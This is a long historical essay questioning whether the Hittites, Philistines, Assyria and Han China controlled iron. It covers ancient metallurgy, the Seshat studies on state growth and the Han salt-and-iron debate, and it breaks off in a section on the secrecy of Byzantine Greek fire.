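The argument that the Hittites hoarded iron relies heavily on one letter. In the thirteenth century BC, an Assyrian king asked the Hittite king Hattušili III for iron. Hattušili replied that his store in Kizzuwatna, in south-eastern Anatolia, had run out of "good iron" and that it was a bad time to produce more. He promised to send some when it was finished, and meanwhile sent a single iron blade for a dagger or sword. Some historians have read this as a polite refusal to arm a rival, but the letter alone cannot show whether Hattušili was withholding iron or his smiths were behind with their work.

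Prices from an earlier period show that iron was then far too expensive to equip soldiers. When merchants from Assur traded at Kanesh, iron there cost up to 40 times its weight in silver, according to *The Innovation and Adoption of Iron in the Ancient Near East* (Erb-Satullo 2019), a review of the texts, excavations and laboratory studies. A later Hittite law set the price of a trained smith at 10 shekels of silver, or about 120 grams, which would have bought about three grams of iron at the highest Kanesh rate. Some of the iron in circulation came from meteorites, including the blade of Tutankhamun's dagger, from the fourteenth century BC. Most iron objects from before 2000 BC that scientists have analysed well are also meteoritic.

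By Hattušili's time iron was more plentiful. Hittite scribes weighed it in minas of about half a kilogram and described an iron throne and a 45-kilogram iron basin. Jana Siegelová, who surveys the texts in Genz and Mielke's *Insights into Hittite History and Archaeology* (2011), finds that iron was first used for royal insignia and ritual weapons, and that larger numbers of iron knives, daggers and spearheads appear only in the empire's last two centuries. Even then, the royal guard carried lances with bronze heads, and craftsmen made arrowheads of copper. If the army had a secret advantage in iron weapons, it would surely have given some of them to the royal guard.

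In the same volume, Hidetoshi Tsumoto reviews the excavated objects. Archaeologists have published about two dozen iron finds from Anatolia in the second half of the second millennium BC, many from disturbed layers that make their dates doubtful. They include chisels, axes, spearheads and daggers, so some people used iron for practical purposes, but bronze objects far outnumber them. Rust accounts for part of the difference, since buried iron corrodes roughly nine times as fast as copper. But rust cannot explain why iron is also rare in the tax lists. The archaeologist Andreas Müller-Karpe tallied the raw metals in them and found that copper made up about 60 per cent, while iron appeared once.

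One of these lists is also evidence against a royal monopoly. It includes 56 iron blades and 16 clubs of "black iron" that provincial communities delivered as tax, and Siegelová concludes that people outside the state smithies were making iron. If so, the knowledge was spread across many villages and would have been hard to guard. The Hittites may also have had little knowledge worth guarding. When Muhly, Maddin and colleagues examined material from the Hittite capital, the results indicated that its metalworkers had poor control over smelting and did not understand how to turn iron into steel. Hattušili's "good iron" may have been steel produced occasionally, but no one has proved it.

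For these reasons specialists no longer believe in a strategic monopoly. Erb-Satullo accepts the smaller claim that the Hittite state took part in making iron, perhaps more than its southern neighbours did. Anatolia was probably the first place where people smelted iron, in small quantities, soon after 2000 BC. Any lead this gave lasted close to a thousand years without producing a power armed with iron. The dates also count against the idea that Hittite smiths carried their secret abroad when the empire fell. In the southern Levant, roughly modern Israel, Palestine and Jordan, the big expansion in iron use came in the tenth and ninth centuries BC, at least two hundred years after the empire's fall.

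### The Philistines and the smiths

According to the Bible (1 Samuel 13:19–22), Israel had no smiths because the Philistines did not want the Hebrews to make swords or spears. Israelites had to pay the Philistines to sharpen their ploughshares, axes and other tools. On the day of battle, King Saul and his son Jonathan were the only Israelites with a sword or spear.

These verses do not mention iron. The Hebrew word for the smith can also refer to other craftsmen, and he could have been working in bronze. The narrator describes disarming a population by controlling its skilled people, which would have worked with any metal. Ancient readers knew this practice. In 2 Kings 24, the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar deports Jerusalem's craftsmen and smiths along with its soldiers. Goliath, the only Philistine whose equipment the Book of Samuel describes in detail, has a helmet, body armour and greaves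 of bronze, and a spear with an iron head.

The author may also have written long after the events. Saul, if he was a historical king, lived around 1000 BC. The price for sharpening a ploughshare was a *pim*, a word translators could only guess at until archaeologists found small stone weights inscribed with it. Most of these weights come from Judah in the eighth and seventh centuries BC, so the detail reflects real commerce, though perhaps that of the author's own time. The author also had a literary reason to leave Saul's men unarmed, since it makes their victory in the next chapter more impressive. Because they win, control of the smiths does not decide the battle even in the story.

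As late as 1982, James Muhly, a historian of ancient metalworking, published an article titled "How Iron Technology Changed the Ancient World and Gave the Philistines a Military Edge". Excavators have since looked much harder for workshops. Smithing leaves hammerscale, tiny flakes of oxidised iron that fly off the hot metal, and archaeologists can pick these out of the soil with a magnet. At Tell es-Safi, the site of Philistine Gath, they found a workshop for both bronze and iron from the late tenth or ninth century BC. But they also found a smithy of about 900 BC at Beth Shemesh, on the border with Judah, and ironworking debris at Megiddo and Hazor, far to the north. People were also smelting iron at Tell Hammeh in Jordan in the same period.

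The earliest known iron workshops are on both sides of the supposed barrier. This doesn't rule out a ban on smiths in Saul's day, because most of the debris dates from after 1000 BC, and Erb-Satullo finds no substantial evidence of iron smelting anywhere in the Middle East before then. But nobody has found the established Philistine iron industry that a monopoly in the eleventh century BC would have required.

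### Was early iron better than bronze?

In Michael Curtiz's film *The Egyptian* (1954), a doctor armed with Hittite iron breaks a general's sword. *Early Iron Age*, a post on the historian's blog Book and Sword, uses the scene to introduce the popular belief that iron shatters bronze. Most people who study ancient weapons reject this belief because of how smiths made early iron.

Pure iron melts at 1,538°C, about 450 degrees hotter than copper, and ancient Near Eastern furnaces could not get it hot enough to pour. Smelters instead used the bloomery process, in which they packed iron ore and charcoal into a furnace and blew in air. The burning charcoal produced carbon monoxide, which took the oxygen out of the ore and left solid grains of metal. The waste rock melted into slag, and much of it ran off, leaving a bloom, a spongy lump of iron with some slag trapped inside. A smith then had to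 heat and hammer the bloom repeatedly to squeeze out the slag and weld the iron together. He could not cast iron in a mould, as he could bronze, so he had to hammer each blade into shape.

Plain bloomery iron is fairly soft. It becomes steel if it takes up a little carbon, usually less than one per cent, in a process called carburisation. A smith can carburise iron by heating it for a long time in contact with charcoal, but a bloomery furnace can also produce patches of steel by accident. Long forging in the open air burns carbon out of the surface. A smith can harden steel by quenching it, which means heating it until it glows and plunging it into water. The sudden cooling traps the carbon in a very hard structure called martensite. Quenched steel is brittle, so smiths later learned to temper it, gently reheating it to make it tougher.

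Metallurgists often measure hardness on the Vickers scale, by pressing a small diamond pyramid into the metal and measuring the dent. A higher number means a harder metal. Exact values vary with the sample, but these are typical:

| Metal | Approximate Vickers hardness |
|---|---|
| Plain iron, not hammered cold | 80–120 |
| Bronze with 10 per cent tin, not hammered cold | 90–110 |
| The same bronze after heavy cold hammering | 200–250 |
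| Steel with 0.5–0.8 per cent carbon, cooled in air | 180–280 |
| The same steel after quenching | 600–850 |

Hammering the edge of a cast bronze blade could make the edge about twice as hard as plain iron and roughly as hard as air-cooled steel. Only quenched steel was clearly harder, so the claim that iron made better weapons depends on whether early smiths made good steel and quenched it.

In 1982 Robert Maddin, a metallurgist, published a study of 51 iron objects from Cyprus, one of the first places to use iron widely. He examined samples under a microscope to see from the metal's internal structure how smiths had treated it. Most of the objects from Lapithos, Idalion and Amathus, which date from the eleventh and tenth centuries BC, contained carbon, and two knives from Idalion had probably been quenched. Maddin argued that such improvements were a key reason for the rise of iron. His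 other samples fit the argument less well. At Kouklia-Skales some objects were heavily carburised and some not at all. At Kition three early pieces had some carbon but most of the later ones did not, which is odd if smiths had mastered a valuable technique. Matasha McConchie, an archaeologist who worked on Anatolian iron, has questioned whether the Idalion knives were quenched.

Studies elsewhere found similarly mixed results. At Taanach and other sites in the southern Levant, many objects were carburised, but many were not, and none showed signs of quenching. More recent work in the region found that most of the steel had less than 0.3 per cent carbon. Without quenching, it would probably have been softer than well-hammered bronze. Vincent Pigott examined ten objects from Hasanlu in north-western Iran and concluded that the smiths had not added the carbon on purpose. In Luristan, in western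 Iran, smiths riveted and crimped parts of iron swords together as if they were working in bronze.

For years the best evidence of early mastery of ironworking was a pick from Mount Adir in Galilee. Its maker had carburised, quenched and tempered it, and the excavators dated it to the twelfth century BC. It now appears to come from the second century BC.

Early smiths may have quenched more blades than the surviving evidence shows, because the cutting edge, which cools fastest in water and is therefore where martensite forms, is also the first part to rust away. Erb-Satullo takes this into account and still doubts that hardness drove the change from bronze to iron. For that, iron would have to have been harder than bronze by a large and regular enough margin for people to notice, and smiths would have to have aimed for that hardness. He thinks that regular hardening may instead have resulted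 from the wide use of iron, as smiths gained practice. A more likely technical turning point is some improvement in smelting that gave larger and more reliable blooms.

### The missing tin

From the 1970s many archaeologists thought that people adopted iron, though it was no better than bronze, because they had run out of bronze. Invaders, rebels or other disasters destroyed many palaces of the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC. These archaeologists argued that the trade in copper and tin collapsed with the palaces, so smiths had to use iron, a local metal they had neglected. Anthony Snodgrass, a British archaeologist, made the first full argument of this kind in 1971, using evidence from Greece. He found that bronze became scarcer there between about 1025 and 950 BC, and that iron spread as contact with Cyprus, the main supplier of copper, declined.

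A clay tablet from the palace of Pylos in southern Greece seemed to show the shortage in progress. Scholars read it as an order to collect "temple bronze" for weapons, which suggested that the palace was desperate enough to have begun melting down sacred objects.

The theory's predictions about bronze turned out to be wrong, although it was attractive because it explained the timing and did not require iron to be superior. If tin had become scarce, smiths should have used less of it in each object, yet bronzes from Greece, Cyprus and the southern Levant show no drop in tin content. Cyprus's copper industry seems to have grown in the thirteenth and twelfth centuries BC, and the island's bronzes from the eleventh to the eighth centuries contain newly smelted metal. Even at Hattusa, the fallen Hittite capital, a workshop was handling metal between 1200 and 1100 BC.

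Muhly, who had supported the theory, became one of its main critics. He argued in 1992 that the phrase on the Pylos tablet means "ship copper", which would make it evidence that copper was still arriving by sea.

In the Arabah valley, on the border between Israel and Jordan, copper production expanded greatly in the same centuries that iron spread. The largest smelting camp, Khirbet en-Nahas, has 50,000 to 60,000 tons of slag and a square fort. People there were adding iron to a growing supply of metal. There were surely brief local shortages that archaeologists might never detect. But shortages also occurred in the Bronze Age, when kings complained to one another about late and meager shipments, so they can't explain why the change to iron came when it did.

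Later explanations still rely on the local availability of iron ore but do not require a bronze shortage. In 1997 Neil Mirau argued that after the great empires withdrew, the small states of the Levant wanted metal that did not depend on long-distance trade. Iron ore was nearby and populations were growing, so local iron was worth having even if bronze was not scarce. In this account the fall of the empires led to the spread of iron, which reverses the older story that invaders with iron weapons brought the empires down.

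Mirau's argument works best for the region he wrote about. The Egyptians had plenty of contact with the Levant and had worked meteoritic iron for two thousand years, but they seem not to have used smelted iron widely until around the Assyrian invasions of the seventh century BC. The southern Caucasus adopted iron without a political collapse coming first, since it escaped the crisis of the twelfth century BC and had a flourishing bronze industry. Local ore made the change possible in all these places, while politics, custom and existing trade affected when people wanted it.

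### Childe's democratic metal

Childe associated bronze with chiefs and kings, but he saw iron's role as the opposite. He valued the "universal availability of cheap and efficient iron tools". Farmers with iron axes could clear forest, plough new land and feed more people. Engels had earlier pointed to the same two properties, iron's hardness and abundance. Later writers summed up the argument by calling iron the "democratic metal".

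Childe knew that this took time. In an article of 1944 he distinguished an early period, in which smiths made iron copies of bronze tools, from a later one in which they used iron for new kinds of object. Snodgrass's later scheme has three stages:

1. Iron is rare, and people use it for ornaments and ceremonial objects but not for the working parts of tools and weapons.
2. Smiths make working blades of iron, but bronze is still more common.
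3. Iron is the main metal for tools and weapons, although bronze remains in use.

Snodgrass thought that technical progress brought about the second stage and economics the third. If he is right, cheap iron could have affected politics only in the third stage, which many regions reached centuries after the conventional start of the Iron Age. The scheme describes the general course well, but Erb-Satullo warns that any transition has a beginning, a middle and an end, and that fitting each region to three stages can hide differences between regions. Snodgrass himself noticed that bronze became more common again for several kinds of useful object in the early first millennium BC.

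The best support for Childe comes from Tell Hammeh. Smelters worked there for about a hundred years in the tenth and ninth centuries BC, apparently seasonally, on a mound where hardly anyone lived. They used ore from a nearby source and made perhaps 50 to 100 kilograms of iron a year. Nothing suggests that a ruler supervised them. At Khirbet en-Nahas, in the same period and not far to the south, people produced copper around a fort, and the site's excavators connect this production with the rise of the kingdom of Edom. In this region, at least, a few families could make iron, while organised powers produced the copper.

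That contrast doesn't hold in Colchis, on the eastern shore of the Black Sea, where people smelted copper at hundreds of scattered sites. Each site got ore from its own mine and produced perhaps a thousandth as much copper as the largest sites in the Levant, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated them. Copper production there was already about as decentralised as metal production could be, so adopting iron could not have spread control of metal much further.

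Childe's argument also assumes that ordinary people lacked metal before iron, but many had it. Excavators of Hittite sites have found no flint sickle blades, so Tsumoto, in Genz and Mielke, infers that Hittite farmers already reaped with metal. Copper sickles and axes of a standard weight of about one kilogram were so common that communities paid taxes in them. In Babylonia, officials collected metal farm tools from peasants at the end of the season, checked them and had them repaired, so the peasants used metal every year but did not control it. Cheaper metal would have made it easier for a farmer to own his sickle, which is a real gain but a much smaller change than the overthrow of an aristocracy.

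The military half of the claim has even less evidence behind it. Iron began to appear regularly only after 1200 BC, when the chariot-using palace states had already fallen or were falling, and bronze was still more common in most places. If iron spears were still rare, peasants carrying them can't have defeated the chariots of the Late Bronze Age.

### Assyria's stockpile

Assyria's rise is evidence against the idea that cheap iron weakened rulers. In the 1850s the French consul Victor Place, excavating at Khorsabad in northern Iraq, found a storeroom full of iron in the palace of the Assyrian king Sargon II. He estimated that it held about 160 tonnes. Sargon built the palace in the late eighth century BC, when Assyria was becoming the largest empire the Near East had yet seen.

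Iron was a luxury in Mesopotamia from the thirteenth to the tenth century BC, and written evidence connects it with the elite. In the ninth century Assyrian kings began to list growing amounts of it among their plunder and tribute. Adad-nirari III claimed to have taken 5,000 talents of iron from Damascus, about 150 tonnes, along with 3,000 talents of bronze. Kings boasted in round numbers, so the figure may be too high. Later kings mentioned iron less often, either because it had become too ordinary to boast about or because they were fighting in places that produced less of it. By then iron had almost replaced bronze in many kinds of Assyrian object.

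Assyria had a great deal of iron, but its quality was unremarkable. The archaeologist Radomír Pleiner examined three pieces from Khorsabad. An adze and a hoe contained hardly any carbon, while an ingot was mostly steel, perhaps by accident. Eight finished objects from Nimrud, another Assyrian capital, were more consistently carburised, but nobody had quenched or tempered them.

Assyria's rivals also had iron. Damascus evidently owned a large stock before the Assyrians took it, and Urartu, a kingdom in eastern Anatolia that competed with Assyria for centuries, had skilled ironworkers. These rivals lost to an empire that could keep large armies in the field, besiege cities and govern what it conquered. Iron helped Assyria equip more men, and its conquests brought in more iron, but a smaller state could not have used 160 tonnes of it.

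It is unclear how far Assyria controlled iron production. Tell Hammeh would have needed between 1,600 and 3,200 years to fill Sargon's storeroom, so the iron must have come from a great many small producers or from large ones that archaeologists have not found. At Tel esh-Shari'a, in the Negev, smiths worked inside the citadel in about the seventh century BC, which may mean that the authorities supervised them. But workshops close to a seat of power did not always belong to it. In the Urartian fortress of Argishtikhinili, for example, a metalworker's house blocked the main eastern gate, which the excavator attributed to bad management.

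The political effects of cheap iron varied. In the southern Levant it suited small states that wanted independence, but two centuries later the empire that conquered them used it to equip its army. An inexpensive weapon gives ordinary people power if they can use it effectively by themselves, but if it works best in a large army, it favours the ruler who can feed, train and command thousands of men.

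### Iron and the size of states

Individual cases like Assyria cannot show whether iron usually made states larger. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has tried to find out with Seshat, a database that records features of past societies century by century. Its sample covers 35 areas in 10 regions of the world.

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues found that an area's level of military technology depended strongly on world population, on how well connected the area was to other centres of innovation, and on earlier breakthroughs such as ironworking and horse riding. The population, territory and administration of the individual state made little difference. This matters for any claim about control, because a large empire had no special ability to produce better weapons, and a place got them mainly through contact with other places that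 had them.

The second study addressed the effect on states. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible causes of the growth of large and complex societies. Their model estimates a society's complexity from what was true a century before. In simplified form it is

$$Y_{i,t+1}=a+bY_{i,t}+\sum_k g_kX_{k,i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

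$Y_{i,t}$ measures complexity in area $i$ and century $t$, such as the size of the state or the number of levels in its administration. The $X_k$ are the possible causes, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the model does not explain. The term $bY_{i,t}$ accounts for the fact that large states tend to stay large. The coefficient $g_k$ shows whether areas with more of cause $k$ later grew more complex than expected from their existing size. The full model also accounts for the influence of neighbouring and culturally related societies.

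Of the 131,072 possible combinations of 17 causes, the best-supported one combined agricultural productivity with military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Irrigation, money, storable grain and belief in moralising gods had less support. Romain Wacziarg, an economist on the team, told *UCLA Anderson Review* that farming was already well understood to be important, and that the team was more surprised by how much cavalry and iron weapons explained.

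This is the best quantitative evidence that iron mattered politically, and it is stronger because the technology came before the growth. The 2021 result also makes it less likely that large states were simply better at acquiring weapons. But there are several reasons to be careful about what the 2022 result means for iron.

Iron weapons and cavalry spread across Eurasia in overlapping centuries, so their effects are hard to separate. The 35 areas are also not independent cases, because most societies learned ironworking from others, and before 1492 the Americas had neither iron smelting nor horses. The model's terms for neighbours reduce this problem but do not remove it. Any strict rule also has large exceptions, such as the Inca, who ruled perhaps ten million people without iron weapons or cavalry.

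According to the project's explanation in the Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, the researchers used military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. A society invests in many kinds of weapon when it faces serious threats. On that reading, the study fits Dafoe's view that competition between societies drives such changes, but it doesn't show that the side with iron beat the side without. Competition can also drive these changes, perhaps more effectively, when both sides have iron.

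The data on early iron are also less certain than they appear when coded as ones and zeros. Soviet-era archaeologists in Georgia excavated smelting sites in Colchis that they took for ironworks, some dated to the early second millennium BC. Erb-Satullo and his colleagues later analysed the slag and found that the sites had smelted copper. The earliest iron-smelting sites they could date in the area were from the middle or later first millennium BC. A database based on the original finding would therefore have been wrong by more than a thousand years. Gaps in the record are also hard to interpret, because a society may have had no iron, its iron may have rusted, or nobody may have looked for it.

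In 2021, Seshat researchers including Whitehouse and Turchin retracted a paper on moralising gods after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. The paper on iron and cavalry is a separate analysis and does not necessarily share that error, but its results depend on decisions about the poorly documented centuries in which iron first spread.

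The Seshat result and the archaeology are compatible if the reasons people adopted iron are considered separately from its later effects. A village smith in the tenth century BC could take up iron because ore was nearby and his customers wanted more tools, without thinking about better swords. Three hundred years later, the accumulated skill and output of many such smiths could help a king equip a larger army than bronze would have allowed. None of this required anyone to keep iron from others. Because ore was so widespread, a ruler who wanted to profit from the metal itself would have had to claim it by law and pay officials to enforce the claim, as the Han emperors of China did in 117 BC.

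## The iron monopoly of Han China

Han China certainly had a monopoly on iron, though the Hittites and Philistines probably never did. In 117 BC Emperor Wu approved a plan for the state to take over the production and sale of iron throughout his empire, which had some 50 million people. He could do it because Chinese smelters mostly worked on a very large scale.

Chinese smelters learned to melt iron, which nobody could do in a bloomery, and were casting it as early as the seventh century BC, as Lam, Zhang and colleagues note in *Provision of iron objects in the southern borderlands of the Han Empire* (2020). They later used blast furnaces, tall shafts which they filled from the top with ore, charcoal and a little limestone while bellows forced air in near the bottom. In a blast furnace the iron absorbs about 4 per cent carbon, which lowers its melting point by nearly 400 degrees, so it runs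 out as a liquid. Founders could pour it into moulds and make ploughshares in quantity. Cast iron is brittle, so they baked the finished tools for days to toughen them. To make wrought iron for smiths, they burned out most of the carbon in a small hearth.

At Guxingzhen, in Henan, archaeologists excavated a Han furnace about four metres long, three wide and perhaps five high. A 20-tonne lump of iron that had solidified inside the furnace lay beside it. Later Chinese furnaces of that size made a few hundred tonnes a year, thousands of times the output of the smelters at Tell Hammeh. These furnaces needed hundreds of people to mine ore, fell trees, burn charcoal and work the bellows.

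Donald Wagner, in *Technology as seen through the case of ferrous metallurgy in Han China*, argues that the monopoly was possible because Chinese ironworks were so much larger than Roman ones. Most Roman iron came from thousands of tiny village furnaces, too many for any emperor to police, whereas a Chinese ironmaster with a thousand workers and customers in several provinces could not escape the state's notice.

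### The iron offices

Emperor Wu needed money for his wars, above all against the Xiongnu, a nomadic confederation on the northern steppe. Ironmasters had made huge fortunes, but they assessed their own taxes and could easily understate their output. The court therefore took over their industry and hired them to run it.

Wagner (2020), in *汉代中国的国家与铁工业*, the Chinese edition of his book on the Han state and the iron industry, describes how the monopoly began. Around 120 BC the government put two tycoons, the salt producer Dongguo Xianyang and the ironmaster Kong Jin, in charge of salt and iron. They worked with Sang Hongyang, a merchant's son who had entered the palace at 13 because he was good at mental arithmetic. They proposed that anyone who cast iron privately should wear an iron fetter on the left foot and lose his equipment. Rich producers became officials, which disgusted the court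 historian Sima Qian, who thought the government was filling up with merchants.

By AD 2 there were 48 iron offices across the empire. Some ran several ironworks, and inscriptions on tools and moulds identify at least three that belonged to the office in Henan commandery. The Guxingzhen works stood a few hundred metres from a city wall, where its smoke bothered the townspeople and it used fuel they also needed. Building in the mountains, close to wood and ore, would have cost less. Wagner thinks officials chose sites near cities because they were easier to supervise, though he adds that archaeologists are also more likely to find ironworks near old cities.

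Wooden documents from a tomb of about 10 BC list the staff of two iron offices in the east of the empire, one with 20 officials and the other with five. Skilled workers ran the furnaces, while convicts did much of the heavy labour. Defenders of the monopoly had warned that private ironmasters gathered dangerous gangs in the mountains, but the state's convict workers also proved dangerous. In 22 BC, 180 convicts from one iron office killed their superiors, stole weapons from an arsenal and fought their way through nine commanderies. Eight years later, 228 convicts from another office got through 19 commanderies.

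### The debate of 81 BC

In 81 BC, six years after Emperor Wu's death, the government invited more than sixty scholars to report on the people's hardships. The scholars asked it to abolish the monopolies on salt, iron and liquor. Sang Hongyang, by then one of the highest ministers, defended them. Some decades later, an official named Huan Kuan expanded the record of the arguments into the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*. Wagner points out that no other source clearly describes a meeting, so the two sides may only have exchanged written statements. The book is better evidence of how people argued about the monopoly than of how the ironworks performed.

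Sang's main argument was that the Xiongnu kept raiding, and without the monopoly's revenue the soldiers on the frontier walls would go cold and hungry. He also thought private control of minerals was politically dangerous. The king of Wu, a relative of the emperors, had used the wealth of his mountains and coast to keep taxes low and win followers, and had led a rebellion in 154 BC. Sang's side argued that state works made better iron because they had ample materials and proper equipment, while families who made it in their spare time were tired and skipped steps. They also argued that state production would give everyone the same price.

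The scholars remembered the family workshops differently. They claimed that fathers and sons had taken pride in making good tools, brought them out to the fields in the busy season, and accepted grain or gave credit. Under the monopoly, they said, tools were brittle and buyers could not choose between good and bad ones. A farmer might travel a long way to buy a tool and find the official away from his post. Prices were so high that some of the poorest tilled with wooden tools. The scholars also complained that the ironworks made large implements to fill their quotas and sometimes forced people to buy unsold tools. Their complaints rested on a moral objection to a government competing with its subjects for profit.

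Archaeologists have tested the complaint about large implements. The biggest Han ploughshares are more than 40 centimetres wide and weigh over 20 kilograms, and some scholars doubted that anyone had used them. The historian Zhang Chuanxi had two copies cast and mounted on a traditional frame, and a pair of oxen pulled them without trouble. He suggested that farmers needed three sizes of ploughshare but the ironworks made mostly the largest, because it filled a quota fastest. Wagner finds this reasonable but unproven. Laboratory studies of early cast-iron tools give Sang some support, since good tools needed several slow heat treatments that a well-equipped foundry could manage more easily.

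The scholars won very little. The government ended the liquor monopoly and closed the iron offices in the capital region, but kept the rest of the salt and iron monopolies. Hayward (2022), who translated part of the *Discourses*, adds that the emperor reduced some demands for labour and military service. A year later, the regent Huo Guang had Sang executed for joining a plot, but Sang's policy continued. A later government abolished the monopolies in 44 BC and restored them three years later. The *Book of Han*, the official history of the dynasty's first two centuries, attributes the restoration to a need for revenue. Wagner suspects that the sudden abolition had also disrupted the supply of iron.

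### How well the ban worked

Bloomeries, which a family could have run out of sight, seem to have disappeared from China by the early Han period, a sign that the ban on private iron worked. Wagner thinks the ban explains this better than competition from blast furnaces, because small bloomeries survived beside blast furnaces for centuries in Europe and America. If the state suppressed them for a generation or two, people would have forgotten how to use them.

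Some or all of the bloomeries may have disappeared before the ban. The Han dynasty began in 206 BC, almost ninety years before the monopoly, and Wagner knew of no properly excavated smelting site from before 117 BC. Archaeologists have since found bloomery furnaces in Guangxi, in the far south, dating from between the Han period and the sixth century AD. No iron office is recorded there, so the ban may have worked only where officials were present to enforce it.

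Enforcement weakened even in the centre. The usurper Wang Mang, who ruled from AD 9 to 23, made death the maximum penalty for breaking his economic controls, but private producers openly ignored the law. After his fall, the restored Han dynasty left the iron offices to local governments and allowed private production again, apart from a short revival of the monopoly in the 80s AD. By the time Wang Mang fell, the state had held legal control of iron for about 140 years, with one brief gap, but it could not enforce that control in the last part of the period.

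### Empress Lü's embargo on Nanyue

The Han court tried to deny iron to foreigners long before it controlled production at home. One target was Nanyue, a kingdom in what is now Guangdong, Guangxi and northern Vietnam, ruled by Zhao Tuo, a former Qin general. The first Han emperor recognised him as king in 196 BC. Twelve years later, according to the Vietnamese annals translated in *ĐVSKTT NK 2*, the government of Empress Lü banned the sale of iron goods at the border markets. In a letter preserved in the *Book of Han*, Zhao Tuo complained that the ban covered metal farm tools, and that Han traders could sell him only male horses, cattle and sheep, which he could not breed.

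Nanyue was vulnerable to such a ban. Lam and colleagues report that nobody has found a cast-iron foundry in the region, although it has iron ore and archaeologists have searched carefully around Zhao Tuo's capital, now Guangzhou. An inventory buried with a high official of Nanyue lists iron implements from Dongyang, a place far to the north, probably in Anhui. This is close to evidence of a buyer who wanted iron and had trouble getting it, which is missing for the Hittites.

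Zhao Tuo didn't submit. He blamed the neighbouring king of Changsha for turning Empress Lü against him, declared himself an emperor and raided Changsha. Heat and disease stopped the army she sent against him. After she died in 180 BC, the new emperor sent an envoy with gifts, and Zhao Tuo agreed to call himself a subject again, though he kept using the title of emperor at home. The embargo had hurt him enough that he went to war, but the Han government secured his nominal submission through diplomacy.

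Han armies conquered Nanyue in 111 BC, more than seventy years after the embargo began, so the embargo can hardly have decided the outcome. The region continued to depend on northern iron. Lam and colleagues examined iron from Han tombs in Guangzhou and found that most of the tools and weapons were made from cast iron, which must have come from outside the region. A few objects were bloomery iron, perhaps made locally, although the slag trapped in them did not closely match slag from the furnaces in Guangxi.

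### Iron and the Xiongnu

Iron was harder to stop at the northern frontier. Ying Shao, a legal commentator of the second century AD, recorded a rule that banned anyone trading with foreigners from taking weapons or iron out through the passes, even if they had bought them in the capital. In 121 BC the authorities condemned some 500 people to death for illegal trade with the Xiongnu. The monopoly began only four years later and ought to have made smuggling harder, since the state now owned the foundries. Wagner raises the possibility that the monopoly and the smuggling were connected, but finds it odd that no Han writer says so, even in the *Discourses*, where it would have helped Sang's case.

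Excavators have found a great deal of iron in Xiongnu graves and settlements, including weapons with Chinese inscriptions. Many historians conclude that traders often broke the law. The finds show that the embargo failed to keep iron weapons from the Xiongnu, but not how many were smuggled, since an inscribed sword could also be loot or a diplomatic gift. The Xiongnu also smelted their own iron in Mongolia, which controls at the passes could not have stopped.

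### Chen Tang's estimate

The *Book of Han* includes a rare contemporary estimate of how much better equipped Han soldiers were. During the reign of Emperor Cheng (33 to 7 BC), the Wusun, another steppe people, besieged a Han governor in Central Asia, and ministers argued for days about how to help him. The emperor consulted Chen Tang, a commander who had defeated and killed a Xiongnu ruler in 36 BC. Chen Tang told him not to worry. He said it had once taken five foreign soldiers to match one Han soldier because their blades were blunt and their bows and crossbows were poor. He had heard that they had since learned a good deal from Han techniques, but he said it still took three. He added that an attacker needed twice the defender's numbers and the Wusun had too few men. A few days later, a message arrived that the siege was over.

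Chen Tang knew steppe warfare at first hand, so his remark is good evidence that an experienced Han officer believed in a large technical advantage and thought it was shrinking. The ratios are weaker evidence, because they are round numbers from a man trying to calm an emperor and are not based on a count of casualties. The end of the siege doesn't confirm them, since he also expected the Wusun forces to fall apart by themselves. His comparison covered more than iron, as Han crossbows had bronze triggers. He thought the foreigners had acquired skill, which a captive or deserter could bring them without carrying any metal through a pass.

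Sima Qian described a campaign of 99 BC in a letter that the NSW Department of Education reproduces in *Defending the north*. He wrote that the general Li Ling's small force fought the Xiongnu for over ten days and killed more than its own number, but was overwhelmed after its arrows ran out and no relief came. Sima Qian had reason to praise the soldiers, because he had been castrated for defending Li Ling at court. Even on his account, though, better weapons were of little use once supplies ran out.

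### Revenue or military superiority

The monopoly is unlikely to have created the Han army's advantage. Han smiths were already making quench-hardened steel weapons before the monopoly began in 117 BC, and Emperor Wu's generals won their greatest victories over the Xiongnu in 121 and 119 BC. The iron offices sold cast-iron tools and raw iron but did not make most of the weapons. Separate state workshops turned some of the raw iron into arms. Control of iron also did not solve the main problem of fighting on the steppe, which was supply. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, no Han army could stay in the field for even a hundred days, so Han victories did not lead to lasting occupation.

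The case for revenue is stronger, because Sang defended the monopoly as a way to pay for frontier defence and a later government restored it when it needed money. The size of the profit is uncertain. Officials probably recorded convict labour as costing nothing, so they may not have known what their iron cost to make. Still, money from salt, iron and liquor helped feed garrisons and maintain walls, so the monopoly contributed indirectly to Han military power.

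State production did not guarantee good weapons either. Around AD 150 the political writer Cui Shi wrote that government arms had been excellent a few generations earlier, when the court took an interest in them and spent freely. Since then, he said, officials had cut costs and craftsmen had stolen materials. He reported that the bravest men on the frontier now made their own weapons and refused to use the government's.

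## Greek fire, a weapon kept secret

Han officials could police ironworks because blast furnaces are hard to hide, but the emperors of Byzantium, the eastern Roman Empire, controlled a weapon by keeping it secret. From the late seventh century to at least the 1180s, their ships sprayed enemies with a burning liquid that stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. The Byzantines called it liquid fire or sea fire, and the crusaders called it Greek fire. Foreigners asked for it, bribed officials for it and captured parts of it, but there is no firm evidence that any of them reproduced the whole weapon.

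The secrecy has also defeated historians. No reliable recipe survives, and Western writers confused matters by using "Greek fire" for almost anything that burned.

### Oil, pump and nozzle

Theophanes, a monk who wrote a chronicle in the early ninth century, credited the weapon to Kallinikos, an architect from Syria who fled to the Byzantines around 672. But Theophanes also wrote that the emperor had stationed ships with siphons, the tubes that projected the fire, a year before that. He may have confused the dates. Charles (2026) suggests in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* that Kallinikos may instead have only improved an existing weapon.

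Because Byzantine writers mentioned thunder and smoke, some nineteenth-century chemists thought the fuel contained saltpetre, which would make it a forerunner of gunpowder. But Kokoszko and Leszka, in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, point out that nobody has found evidence of saltpetre in Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century. Another theory relied on quicklime, which heats up violently in water. The Byzantines could light their fire without water, though, and experiments with quicklime in the open sea produced very little.

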